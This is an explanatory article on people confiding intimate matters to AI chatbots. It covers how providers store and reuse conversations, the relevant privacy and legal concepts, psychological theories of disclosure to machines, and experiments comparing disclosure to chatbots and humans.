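# Intimate disclosure to AI chatbots and how private it is

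## What is at issue: a private-feeling conversation and a stored record

An AI chatbot is a program that replies to typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. People use chatbots to look things up and draft emails, and many also talk to them about illness, grief, debt, sex, crime and thoughts of suicide, much as they might with a therapist or in a diary. They are usually alone, on a phone or laptop, and the conversation feels private. But the company that runs the chatbot (the provider) stores a record of the conversation on its own computers and may use it again.

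In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, the law professor Theodore Christakis gives the example of a message from a man who has had headaches and nausea for three weeks and is terrified that the cause is serious. He has not told his wife, because she is already worried about her mother's diagnosis. He might type this into a general chatbot at one in the morning, while she sleeps in the next room.

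### The path of the message

His phone encrypts the message and sends it to the provider's server, a computer in a data centre. This encryption stops the owner of the Wi-Fi network and the telephone company from reading the message. The provider can still read it, because the server decrypts the text on arrival. It does so because the language model, the program that generates the reply, ordinarily works on readable text.

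Software on the server then sends the model the provider's standing instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation and the new message. It does this for every reply because the model keeps nothing from one reply to the next. By the man's tenth message, the sentence about his headaches has been sent to the model ten times.

Around the same time, a safety classifier may score the text for signs of self-harm, violence or other dangers. The classifier is a separate program, often a smaller model. A low score has no effect, but a high one may change the reply, for instance by adding a helpline number, or put the conversation in a queue for a human reviewer. The score is also new data about the man that he did not write and normally cannot see.

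The server also keeps a log, which engineers use to trace faults and abuse. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, lists the data a chat can generate besides its words: identifiers for the account, device and browser, the internet address, a rough location, the time, and any classifier flags. Someone with only the log could still tell that an account was active at one in the morning, and from roughly where.

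The man knows about only one part of the record, his chat history, which lists past conversations in the app. If he deletes the conversation, it disappears from the list at once, but copies in logs, backups or a reviewer's queue may remain longer, on schedules the provider sets.

A chatbot's memory feature stores facts about a user and reuses them in later chats. Engineers build it in roughly two ways. The system can write short notes during a conversation, such as "three weeks of headaches; has not told wife". Or software can search old conversations for passages related to a new message, or periodically condense them into a summary of the user. In both designs, the software adds the resulting text to the model's input, so a question about travel insurance a month later may get an answer that mentions the headaches. Deleting the original chat does not necessarily delete a note, because the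 note is a separate copy.

People easily confuse memory with training. In training, engineers use many conversations to adjust the model's internal numbers, which can affect its replies to everyone. Memory leaves the model unchanged and affects only its replies to one user. Christakis worries that, over months or years, memory can gather a person's medical history, work troubles and moods into one profile, which is then available for other purposes.

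Christakis divides those later purposes into uses within the provider and access by outsiders. The provider's staff may use the chat to train models, read it to check quality or safety, use it to choose advertisements, or pass it to contractors. Among outsiders, an opponent in a lawsuit may demand the chat through discovery (the stage at which each side can require relevant records from the other side and from third parties), a government may order the provider to hand it over, or a thief may steal it. Providers differ in which internal uses they allow, and users can change some of these through their settings. A "temporary" chat, for example, generally stays out of the visible history, memory and training, but the provider still keeps it for a short time for security and to prevent abuse.

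### Self-disclosure and two kinds of privacy

Psychologists call what the man did self-disclosure, which means telling another party personal information about oneself. They measure it by amount and intimacy, and his message scores high on both. It contains symptoms, their duration, his fear, a secret within his marriage and a fact about his mother-in-law. If he had typed "headache nausea three weeks" into a search engine, he would have revealed the symptoms and little else. This difference is Christakis's main answer to the objection that chatbots raise no privacy problem that search engines did not raise twenty years ago. It is a large difference, but one of degree, since a long search history can also be very revealing.

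Perceived privacy is how private a person believes a particular conversation is, whether or not they are right. A person's general opinion of AI is a poor guide to this belief. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about seven in ten expected AI to make their personal information less secure. A person can expect this and still feel unobserved when talking to a chatbot late at night.

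The word "private" also covers two protections. Social privacy is protection from people one knows, such as family, friends and colleagues. Institutional privacy is protection from the companies, courts and governments that hold the record or can obtain it. Kate Raynes-Goldie used this distinction in a 2010 study of young Facebook users, who cared much more about which acquaintances could see their pages than about what Facebook did with those pages.

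A chatbot can protect social privacy well while protecting institutional privacy poorly. It has no mutual friends with the user and will not tell their family what they said. For many people, that is the protection that matters. KPRC Click2Houston's news story *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026) covers a *JAMA Pediatrics* study in which 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had sought mental health advice from chatbots. Nearly two-thirds of them had told nobody, including parents and friends, that they did so.

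Older confidants protect people in other combinations:

| Confidant | Which acquaintances might find out | What institutions hold or can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Paper diary | Anyone at home who opens it | No company has a copy; police or a court may be able to get the original |
| Close friend | The friend, and whomever the friend tells | Usually no record, though a court can call the friend as a witness |
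| Therapist | Normally nobody | Clinical notes, with legal limits on who may see them |
| Consumer chatbot | Nobody, unless they get into the phone or account | The full text and the data around it, on the provider's servers |

The two protections are connected. If the man and his wife later divorce and her lawyer obtains his chats, the record passes from an institution to the person he was hiding it from. And because users experience social privacy directly, a chatbot that offers a lot of it may raise perceived privacy, and with it self-disclosure, without changing institutional privacy.

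### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers one way to judge whether a given use of the man's message wrongs him. Nissenbaum, a philosopher of information technology, set out the theory in a 2004 article and developed it in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010). She argues that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person shared it. She rejects the idea that privacy is simply secrecy, or simply control over one's data.

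Describing an information flow requires specifying whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is transmitted. Nissenbaum calls the last of these the transmission principle, such as "in confidence" or "by court order." Changing any of the five can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

In a clinic, the norms for sharing information are old and fairly clear. A patient tells a doctor about headaches in confidence, to get treatment. Nobody objects when the doctor sends the details to a neurologist, because referral is part of medical care, but everybody would see it as wrong to send the same details to the patient's employer.

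When the man tells the chatbot, he is the sender, but the information is also about his wife and her mother, who took no part in the conversation. The recipients are the software and the company behind it, with its employees and contractors. The transmission principle is the hard part. The man may assume terms like the clinic's, because he is talking about what he would discuss at a clinic and the replies sound like a clinician's. The provider goes by its terms of service, which he accepted when he opened the account and probably did not read.

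A provider could fairly answer that he did accept them, that a chatbot is not a doctor, and that a new kind of conversation may have its own norms. Nissenbaum accepts that inherited norms can be challenged. In her theory, a new flow of information can be legitimate if it serves the values and purposes of the setting at least as well as the old one did. Each use therefore has to be judged separately. Human review of a message about suicide resembles medical practice, where a therapist may break confidence to protect a patient in danger. Using the headaches to choose an advertisement is much harder to defend as part of health care.

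The theory is weakest where norms have not settled, as with chatbots. Much then depends on which setting people believe they are in when they confide. If most users already regard the chat window as a semi-public tool, the argument that reusing what they said betrays them is much weaker.

### Three legal ideas

The law has three separate instruments here, and public discussion often runs them together.

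- **Data protection** law governs how organisations collect, use and keep information about identifiable people. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, gives the man rights to see and erase his data, and it also lets a provider use his chats if the provider has a lawful ground.
- A **confidentiality duty** is a legal obligation not to reveal or misuse what someone has confided. Doctors and lawyers owe it because of their role.
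- **Privilege** is a rule of evidence that lets a person keep certain communications out of legal proceedings, such as those with a lawyer or, in the United States, a psychotherapist.

These protections differ in practice when a court seeks the record. A confidentiality duty forbids a doctor to gossip or sell the notes, but it often gives way to a court order. Privilege can defeat the order. Data protection law mostly regulates how the record is handled and does not keep it from a judge. Data protection law and the provider's own promises may cover a consumer chatbot, meaning one offered to the general public on a free or personal plan, but Christakis concludes that nothing resembling professional secrecy governs what people tell it.

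### Kinds of chatbot, and how many people confide in them

Which rules apply also depends on the product. General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions on any subject, and confiding is one use among many. Companion chatbots, such as those on Character.ai, act as a friend, partner or confidant over time, so personal talk is their purpose. Clinical tools are chatbots that a health service or medical company offers as part of care, and they may fall under the health service's own duties. In the United States, the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to health-care providers, insurers and the firms that handle data for them. It does not cover symptoms that people describe to an app they have chosen for themselves.

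About half of US adults now use chatbots, according to a February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues. One adult in ten uses them for emotional support or advice. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* puts medical advice at 20% and companionship at 4%. Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

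Other estimates are higher. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, report that 65% of US adults polled in May had used a large language model in the past week. Three months of growth would hardly explain the gap. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, describes a study in which nearly a third of adult users of generative AI, and almost half of those in severe psychological distress, had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Part of the difference from Pew's one in ten is that Pew's figure is a share of all adults, equal to about a fifth of those who use chatbots. The study's wider definition of help may account for some of the rest.

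OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users worldwide in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). The number of separate people may be lower, because a person with several accounts or devices can count more than once. OpenAI's own researchers acknowledged this in a 2025 study, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*.

### What each kind of evidence can contribute

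Researchers have studied the subject in several ways, each of which covers a different part of the man's story. Theories of disclosure suggest why he told a machine what he would not tell his wife, and they make predictions that can be tested. If fear of judgment was holding him back, people should disclose more when they believe no human is present. Experimenters can check this by randomly assigning people to a machine or a human listener, which isolates the cause. But the setting is artificial. Volunteers know that researchers will see their answers and may keep their worst secrets to themselves.

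Chat logs contain what people typed for their own reasons. They rarely include who the writers were or what they believed about their privacy, and the logs that reach researchers may not be typical. They also leave out people who don't use chatbots. Surveys and interviews can reach those people. When Gottfried and colleagues asked adults who do not use chatbots for their reasons, worries about data privacy and accuracy ranked second to lack of interest. Researchers can also use surveys to ask users directly what they believe, though answers vary with the wording of the questions and people misremember their own behaviour.

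The main evidence about providers comes from audits of company policies. Christakis compared the published terms, help pages and on-screen notices of five chatbots as they stood in February 2026. Such an audit can establish what a company reserves the right to do and how clearly it tells users, but not what happens inside its systems. Christakis does not claim otherwise, and he treats unclear documents as a finding. Researchers can also test how accurately a model infers facts that a person never stated, or whether it reproduces text from its training data. These results show what is possible but provide little evidence of how often anyone does it.

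Court cases and leaks are the strongest evidence that chats can leave a provider's servers in a particular way, because someone's chats already have. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, because most conversations never interest a lawyer, and the ones that become public tend to involve a crime, a death or a large lawsuit.

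## Theories of why people confide in machines

People began confiding in chatbots almost as soon as the first one existed. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that replied to typed English sentences. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns a patient's remarks back into questions. Weizenbaum published an account of the program in 1966, and in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967) he described what happened when his secretary tried it.

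Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on his chatbot ELIZA for a long time and knew that it was a machine. One day she asked if she could talk to it, and after typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room.

ELIZA searched a sentence for keywords, matched it against a pattern and rearranged some of its words into a reply. One pattern matched sentences saying that a family member drinks. The program could then pick out the relative and use a word such as "father" in its answer, though it held no information about fathers or drinking. When it found no keyword, it printed a stock remark or went back to something the user had typed earlier.

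Weizenbaum thought ELIZA's users kept feeling understood partly because of what they assumed about the program. If a psychiatrist hears about a boat ride and replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes he has some purpose in asking. ELIZA's users made the same assumption. Weizenbaum had also told first-time users to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist and to stay in the role of patient, so the setting invited confession before the program printed anything.

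In 1967 Joseph Weizenbaum offered the story of his secretary's conversation with his chatbot, ELIZA, as evidence of how well it maintained the illusion of understanding. By 1976, when he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, reactions like hers alarmed him. In a passage from that book, quoted in Berry's *The Limits of Computation*, he wrote that he was surprised people treated the computer as something they could usefully address "in intimate terms".

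The story is a single anecdote from Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA. Berry and Ciston (2024), who searched the archives for the secretary, accept that she used the program but point out that later writers often confuse her with the "young lady" in Weizenbaum's sample conversation. Nobody has recorded why she wanted him to leave. She may have had something intimate to type, or she may have disliked having her boss read over her shoulder. Either way, she was protecting her social privacy. The terminal printed its conversations on paper, so a record existed whether or not he was in the room. Some other users did worry about the record and refused to let Weizenbaum keep a copy of their sessions, according to *Joe and Eliza* in Invention & Technology.

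### Online disinhibition

One explanation is that people open up when nobody can see them. In *The Online Disinhibition Effect*, the psychologist Suler (2004) tried to explain why people say things online that they would hold back face to face. He calls some of this, such as threats and abuse, toxic disinhibition. Confiding secrets and fears is benign disinhibition, although he notes that people may later regret it. He proposed six contributing factors, which fit chatbots unevenly.

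Suler's factor of invisibility applies well to chatbots. A person typing sees no frown or bored look and need not think about their own face. Suler compares this to a psychoanalyst sitting behind the patient so that the patient cannot read the analyst's reactions. In another factor, solipsistic introjection, readers hear a message as a voice in their own head and build the sender's character from memories and wishes. The exchange can then feel like talking to oneself, which feels safer than talking to others. With a chatbot, the reader has even more to invent, and no real person will later contradict what they imagined.

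Suler also thought that authority weakens online, because a doctor or a boss appears without the office and clothes that signal their status. This may help someone who is shy around doctors describe symptoms to a chatbot. Dissociative imagination, the sense that online life is a make-believe world with its own rules, seems more relevant to role-play with a companion chatbot than to a question about headaches.

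Suler's points about anonymity and delay fit chatbots less well. He argued that people feel freer when others cannot connect their words to the rest of their lives, yet many people log in to a chatbot with their usual email address. He thought delay helped because the writer of an email does not have to face an immediate reaction, but a chatbot replies in seconds. Still, a user can close the app halfway through a confession without offending anyone.

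The theory predicts that people disclose more in text than on video, and more when they feel unidentifiable. Because it concerns the channel, it gives no strong reason to expect more openness with a chatbot than with an unseen human stranger. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) propose one such reason, "machine-mediated disinhibition", which they define as a loss of restraint that comes from believing the listener is a thing and therefore incapable of moral judgment. If they are right, people should reveal more to software than to a human using the same chat window, but their experiment on imagined mental health consultations did not find this.

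Suler warns against concluding that a person's disinhibited self is their real one. Someone who is guarded at dinner and frank online is showing two sides of themselves, and neither is truer. This is a reason not to read another person's late-night chats as their secret true opinions.

### The machine heuristic

S. Shyam Sundar, who studies the psychology of media at Penn State University, proposed that many people use a heuristic, or mental shortcut, when they deal with machines. They assume that machines are objective, precise and secure. A cue on the screen, such as a robot icon or the words "automated assistant", brings this assumption to mind. The user then applies it to the program and feels safe enough to type something they would not tell a clerk.

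Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information* describes a study by Sundar and Jinyoung Kim in which people who believed machines were more trustworthy than humans were more willing to give a credit card number to an automated travel agent than to a human one. The type of agent made no difference to people without that belief. A card number is not embarrassing, so the result concerns fear of theft or misuse more than fear of judgment. Sundar suggests that people may think machines do not gossip or try to exploit their information.

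This belief is only partly true of chatbots, because the provider can read the chats. Sundar himself warned that developers could exploit users' trust in machines. Even an honest "AI" label may lead users to assume that no human will see the chat.

*Machine heuristic* (Yang and Sundar, 2024) presents a seven-item scale for measuring how strongly someone holds this rule of thumb about machines. It also identifies six groups of words that people associate with machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. None of the six is about keeping secrets. A person could therefore think a machine is fair without trusting it to keep secrets, so a study of confiding would need to ask about both.

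Sundar's theory predicts that people disclose more to a program that is plainly a machine, mainly if they believe machines are more trustworthy than humans with personal information. Giving the program a human face and name should weaken the effect.

### Computers as social actors

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, communication researchers at Stanford University, argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people respond to computers and other media much as they respond to people. To test this, they repeated established social psychology experiments with a computer in place of one of the humans.

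Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed experiments in which people were polite to computers, returned favours to them and applied gender stereotypes to them. They argued that people do this mindlessly, out of social habit, and not because they secretly think of computers as human. A few familiar signals, such as turn-taking in ordinary language, are enough to trigger the habit even in people who know the computer is only a machine. Weizenbaum's secretary fits this account, since she knew what ELIZA was and still treated typing to it as a private conversation.

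If people carry their social habits over to machines, they should also carry over their habits of confiding. The best known of these is reciprocity, the tendency to answer one personal revelation with another. It is important in social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973. They described a relationship as a gradual movement through layers of personality, often compared to those of an onion. Two people begin with jobs and tastes, and move on to fears and shames as long as the benefits of the exchange seem to outweigh the drawbacks. Disclosure grows in breadth (the range of topics) and depth (how intimate they are).

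The theory predicts that people will start with small talk when they use a chatbot and share secrets later, and that they will open up faster if the program appears to confide in them. Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, found that both reciprocity and the order of questions affected whether people would reveal intimate things to a computer. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion chatbots, many of whom described disclosures that deepened over time.

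The theory does not easily explain the man from the previous section, who might type his worst fear in his first message. People also sometimes tell their troubles to a stranger on a train whom they will never see again, and a new chatbot resembles that stranger. A chatbot with a memory feature resembles the stranger less, because it can recall the conversation the next day.

Reciprocity is also lopsided with a chatbot. When two friends exchange secrets, both have a reason to be discreet, because each could expose the other. A chatbot's confidences are generated text, and the provider loses nothing if the user repeats them. The user may feel the usual urge to confide in return without getting the protection that normally comes with it.

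### Communication privacy management

In communication scholar Sandra Petronio's theory of communication privacy management, people feel that they own their private information and have the right to control who knows it. They draw a boundary around it and develop rules for sharing it, and anyone they tell becomes a co-owner who is supposed to follow those rules. When a co-owner breaks the rules, or the two sides understood them differently, Petronio calls the result turbulence, and people tighten or renegotiate their rules.

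Friends can negotiate privacy with a request as simple as "don't tell my sister". A chatbot may well generate a promise in response to the same request, but the provider is also a co-owner of the information and was not party to that promise. Chiu and Foote point out that the conversation partner and the system that collects the data cannot be clearly separated within the chat. A user may therefore apply rules meant for friends to a relationship with a company. Turbulence could come when headaches the user mentioned earlier reappear in an answer about travel insurance.

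Petronio's theory suggests that people will disclose selectively, perhaps describing an affair but leaving out names, and will become more guarded after an unpleasant surprise. It is less useful for predicting how much someone will tell a machine compared with a person, because almost any pattern of telling and withholding fits some rule. Researchers have to learn a person's rules before they can predict anything from them.

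### The privacy calculus

Petronio assumes that people weigh risks against benefits. Researchers who study online commerce have turned the same idea into a simple model, the privacy calculus. In one version, a person discloses something if

B > S + p × L

where B is the benefit of telling, S is the social cost (embarrassment, judgment, burdening the listener), p is the perceived probability that the secret gets out, and L is the loss if it does.

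As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that someone would gain 10 from telling a particular secret and would lose 100 if it were exposed.

| Listener | S | p | p × L | Total cost | Decision when B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 12 | 0.01 | 1 | 13 | Keeps the secret |
| Chatbot that seems private | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 2 | Tells it |
| Chatbot that seems likely to leak | 1 | 0.12 | 12 | 13 | Keeps the secret |

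Suppose a person thinks a friend and a chatbot are equally unlikely to leak a secret, at 1% each. They would still confide only in the chatbot if the social harm of telling the friend outweighed the benefit of confiding, and a perfect guarantee of the friend's secrecy would not change that. If confiding has a benefit of 10, telling the chatbot has a social harm of 1, and a leak would do 100 in harm, the person stops confiding in the chatbot only when their estimate of the chance of a leak reaches 9%, because 1 + 0.09 × 100 equals 10. A news story that raised their estimate from 1% to 8% would worry them more, but they would still confide.

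Decisions to share graver secrets are more sensitive to the risk of exposure. If the loss L were 1,000 and everything else stayed the same, a 1% risk would add 10, bringing the total to 11, and the person would keep quiet. In practice the benefit B may rise too, since people often most need to talk about the things that could hurt them most.

In the formula, p is the person's own estimate of the chance of exposure. Someone who believed the chance was 0.01 when it was really 0.12 would tell the chatbot, expecting to gain 8, but would lose 3 on average.

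The social cost depends on the listener, so it can fall for a chatbot and stay the same for everyone else. In the example, S for the friend is still 12 the next morning. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disclosure is not destigmatization* that this usually happens with mental illness. Chatbots make it socially easier to talk about, but people may still expect judgment from family, employers and clinicians.

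It is doubtful that anyone actually calculates like this. *User Disbelief in Privacy Paradox* (Gambino, Kim and colleagues, 2016) reports on focus groups about online privacy, including the privacy paradox, the mismatch between people's stated concerns and their conduct. Participants often disclosed things with little thought and were surprised when the researchers confronted them with what they had done. A defender of the calculus could reply that people arrive at p through shortcuts such as the machine heuristic. But with four adjustable quantities, the model can explain any decision afterwards. Researchers can test it only if they measure the quantities in advance or change one while holding the others constant.

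The formula also treats each disclosure as a separate decision, although remarks add up in a provider's record.

### Where the theories conflict

Sundar's machine heuristic and machine-mediated disinhibition both imply that people confide in a chatbot because it is not a person, so making it more human should bring back the fear of judgment. If Reeves and Nass are right that people carry social habits over to machines, a more humanlike chatbot should lead people to disclose more, at least when it is warm and discloses things itself. But embarrassment is also a social habit, so it might carry over along with reciprocity and lead people to disclose less.

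Comparing a typical chatbot with a human listener cannot settle this, because they differ both in what people believe they are and in how they behave. An experimenter would need to vary these separately. Half the volunteers would be told they were chatting with software and half that they were chatting with a person, but all the replies would come from the same source. Within each group, half would see a name, a face and a warm style, and the rest would see plain text. Alsaad and colleagues did the first part by putting different labels on the same transcript. Liu's *Trust in human or machine* (2019) addressed the second by testing whether humanlike cues in a health chatbot affect people's willingness to disclose.

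If people revealed more whenever they believed the listener was software, and less when it had a face, that would support the theories in which a machine feels safe because it is a machine. If the warm style increased disclosure whatever people believed about the listener, that would better support Reeves and Nass. Under Suler's theory, disclosure should differ little as long as everyone types unseen. Another possibility is that volunteers who know they are talking to software and find it warm would disclose the most. In the calculus, the software label would lower S and the warmth would raise B. Companion chatbots offer both.

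People's reasons for confiding likely also depend on the subject. Fear of judgment probably matters most when the subject is sex or debt, while someone in grief may care more about getting a kind reply, so an experiment that covered only one of these subjects could favour the wrong theory. Repeating the conversations over several weeks would test Altman and Taylor's theory, which implies that people reveal more personal things as they get to know someone. If people confide simply because they trust machines, they should be frank from the first message.

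To test whether people confide in chatbots because they expect staff not to read their chats, an experimenter could truthfully tell half the volunteers that staff might. A sharp drop in disclosure would mean that these volunteers had been counting on that privacy. If disclosure barely changed, they may have thought the risk was small, or they may have been concerned mainly about friends and family. Asking volunteers beforehand who they imagined reading the chat would help distinguish between these explanations.

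## Experiments: do people tell machines more?

Several teams have run versions of these tests, and their results disagree. This is partly because researchers use "disclosure" to mean different things: the number of words someone types, the share of those words that concern feelings, a rating of how intimate the conversation felt, or a guess about what one would tell a doctor.

Effect sizes make the studies easier to compare. They give the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much participants vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

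### A machine or a person

Gale Lucas, a social psychologist at the University of Southern California, and her colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2014. They brought 239 adults into a laboratory for a mock clinic intake interview, as Hatmaker reports in *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor*. An animated figure on a screen, which the researchers call a virtual human, interviewed them. The researchers told some participants that a computer ran the figure by itself and the others that a person was operating it.

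People who believed they were alone with the computer were less afraid of disclosing and answered more openly. The researchers, quoted in Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?*, explained that the effect "comes from the sense that no one is observing or judging". Alsaad and colleagues report in their survey of this research that these participants also did less to manage the impression they made and showed their emotions more strongly.

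*It's Only a Computer*, a companion paper by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, separates the effect of what participants believed from the effect of what actually operated the figure. A hidden person operated it in some interviews and software in others, regardless of what participants had been told. Participants who believed they were talking to a computer were less resistant to disclosing. The actual operator affected only their ratings of the system's usability.

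This is good evidence that an unseen human listener makes people more guarded. It is weaker evidence that people prefer a machine to a doctor, because the comparison group never met a doctor in person. They talked to a cartoon with a stranger behind it, which may combine the drawbacks of both. Lucas described the finding to USC Today as a difference between what people admit in person and what they admit anonymously. By that account, the experiment is as much about who is listening as about machines, and a chatbot user who learned that a reviewer might read the chat would be closer to the more guarded group.

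Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner (2018) studied how people benefit from confiding. They had 98 people talk on an online chat platform with a partner whom the researchers introduced as either a chatbot or a person. Human confederates wrote all the replies, so the "chatbot" never misunderstood anyone or repeated itself. According to the summary in *Replika in the Metaverse*, people who disclosed to the supposed chatbot benefited as much emotionally, relationally and psychologically as those who disclosed to the supposed human, and talking about feelings helped more than talking about facts. So believing that the listener is software does not seem to reduce the benefits of confiding. The study doesn't show whether that belief makes people confide in the first place.

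*Digital Confessions* (2024) reports an experiment with 286 people that varied whether the partner was a chatbot or a human and how empathetic it was. Participants rated their own disclosures as equally intimate with either partner. They feared judgment less with the chatbot but trusted the human more. In the researchers' analysis, only perceived anonymity had a direct effect on intimacy, while fear of judgment and trust did not.

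The most detailed of these experiments is by Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. Students in Germany exchanged answers with a partner of the same gender to a set of questions that psychologists use to make strangers feel close quickly. Some got small talk, and others got personal questions, for example about their most treasured memory. Volunteers, or Google's PaLM 2 model playing invented 25-year-old students, had written the partner's answers beforehand, and the software added random pauses so that the exchange felt live.

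In the first study, the researchers told all 322 participants that their partner was human. After the personal questions, people felt closer to the partner when the model had written the answers. Closeness was 4.48 with the model and 3.85 with humans on a scale of nine pictures of overlapping circles, a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations. People also opened up slightly more to the model. By a software count, words about themselves, emotions or social life made up about 34.8% of their replies to the model and 33.3% of their replies to humans, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

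The second study, with 334 people (some of them from the first), varied whether the partner was labeled an AI or a human. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI felt less close to the partner than those who believed they were talking to a human (3.72 against 4.17) and wrote shorter replies (182 words against 198). Both gaps are about a quarter of a standard deviation. The share of personal words was 34% under either label, which works out to roughly 62 personal words to an "AI" and 68 to a "human".

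There are two reasons to be cautious about those numbers. A word count of this kind gives "I miss my friends" a very high score and a plain account of an unpaid loan a fairly low one. The partner labelled as an AI also had a name, an age and a degree course, which is odd for an AI. A chatbot without these human details might have done better or worse.

Alsaad and colleagues found the clearest preference for humans. They recruited 373 adults online and asked them to imagine a mental health consultation, using a transcript. It opened with someone feeling cut off from friends and family, and ended with the other party asking whether the person ever saw or heard things that others don't. Participants then rated how likely they would be to disclose private mental health information. Ratings averaged 4.78 among those who imagined a doctor in the room, 4.23 among those who imagined a doctor typing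 remotely, and 3.85 among those who imagined a chatbot.

Willingness to confide differed by 0.59 standard deviations between the doctor in the room and the chatbot. The difference between the typing doctor and the chatbot was 0.22, which could easily be chance. The paper's main conclusion, that people are less willing to confide in chatbots than in humans, therefore depends on the face-to-face group, whose participants saw no picture of the conversation while everyone else saw a phone screen. The comparison with the typing doctor had a worse problem, because many people in that group seem to have thought "Dr. Johnny Doe" was a bot, despite his human icon. Asked whether they had chatted with a machine, the typing doctor's group averaged 5.12 out of 7, compared with 5.92 in the chatbot group.

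The researchers attribute the result to a lack of trust in AI. That may well be right, but they measured only willingness to disclose and disinhibition, not trust.

### What the machine is like

In a second group of experiments, everyone talks to a machine, but its behavior varies. The most direct test of reciprocity over time comes from Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues (2020), who had 47 people chat with a bot for three weeks. During small talk, one version revealed nothing about itself, and the others revealed a little or a lot. People whose chatbot revealed things about itself gave deeper answers to sensitive questions, and the effect lasted all three weeks. They also enjoyed the chats more and felt closer to the bot. With 47 people in three groups, the estimates must be rough, but few experiments in this field last longer than an afternoon.

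Kleinert and colleagues saw a weaker version of the same pattern. The model used more personal language in its answers than the human volunteers did (38% of words against 32%), and participants whose partner revealed more also revealed more themselves. The correlation was 0.18, so the partner's openness accounts for about 3% of the variation in theirs. Nobody had instructed the model to be forthcoming. It had invented the lives of six students, so revealing personal details carried no risk for it.

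In *You Go First*, 86 people chatted with a human posing as a chatbot. In one condition, the chatbot disclosed things about itself, and those participants trusted it more but did not feel any more like its friends.

Jang, Lee and Song (2026), in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, suggest that how personal a machine's disclosures should be depends on its appearance. They gave 193 Korean students a short scripted session with an AI counsellor shown either as a photograph of a woman or as a faceless device. The counsellor stated the relevant points as fact, repeated them as something another person had told it, or described them as its own painful experience. With the faceless device, feelings of intimacy averaged 3.25 on a seven-point scale when it stated facts and 4.21 when it repeated someone else's story, but were lower again when it described the experience as its own. With the woman's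 photograph, ratings generally rose as the disclosures became more personal.

It is unclear what this means for users' own confiding, because participants could only respond by pressing buttons with ready-made replies. The researchers also removed 21 people from one of the six conditions, the faceless device with the second-hand story, after a suspicious burst of similar responses. Removing them was probably correct, but the device did best in that condition.

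In another experiment, covered in the review *From robots to chatbots*, users disclosed less to a counselling chatbot when it had a visual interface cue, especially if its personality was introverted. This fits the idea that a face makes people feel watched again.

Introducing a chatbot as human seems to change what people tell it. Gabriella Warren-Smith, Guy Laban and colleagues had 22 adults talk to the same scripted bot twice, once as "Chatbot D12" and once as "Sam", a human research assistant. Dolan (2025) reports in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* that people wrote more to Sam, felt they had disclosed more and found the conversation more comforting, although most suspected that Sam was also a bot. Their answers to D12 were shorter but more emotional, and they rated D12 as slightly friendlier.

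Which listener got more disclosure depends on whether one counts words or feeling. Laban concedes that the effects are not dramatic, and with 22 participants a few talkative people could change the results. The questions were also mild, covering work, health, social life and goals. Still, the finding counts against any theory in which people decide what the listener is before deciding what to tell it. Participants had mostly seen through the label, but it still affected them, much as Nass and Moon would have predicted.

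*Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health*, by Qin, Nan and colleagues, combined 25 experiments with 4,525 participants on chatbots that show social skills such as empathy, humour, small talk and self-disclosure. These skills improved users' opinion of the chatbot by 0.45 standard deviations and their psychological outcomes by 0.49. The effects on how much people used the chatbot (0.11) and on their health (0.18) were too small to distinguish from zero. Users' better opinion of these chatbots is a reason to expect them to confide more, but the paper did not measure how much they revealed.

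### Notices, controls and promises

None of these experiments set out to change how private people believed the record of their conversation was, so none directly tests whether perceived privacy causes disclosure. *Digital Confessions* found a suggestive link between perceived anonymity and intimacy, but the researchers did not vary how anonymous people felt. People who had already decided to say something intimate may have then convinced themselves that it was safe.

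Survey researchers studied a version of this question long before chatbots. In 1995, the American survey methodologist Eleanor Singer and her colleagues reviewed experiments on promises of confidentiality and found that such promises improve responses a little when the questions are sensitive. An earlier study by her group found that an elaborate promise can backfire because it leads people to expect alarming questions. Laura Brandimarte, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein found in *Misplaced Confidences* (2013) that people who had more control over whether their answers would be published became more willing to reveal sensitive things, even when the real risk that others would see and use them was higher. If that carries over to chatbots, a delete button could lead people to confide more without protecting them enough to offset the added risk.

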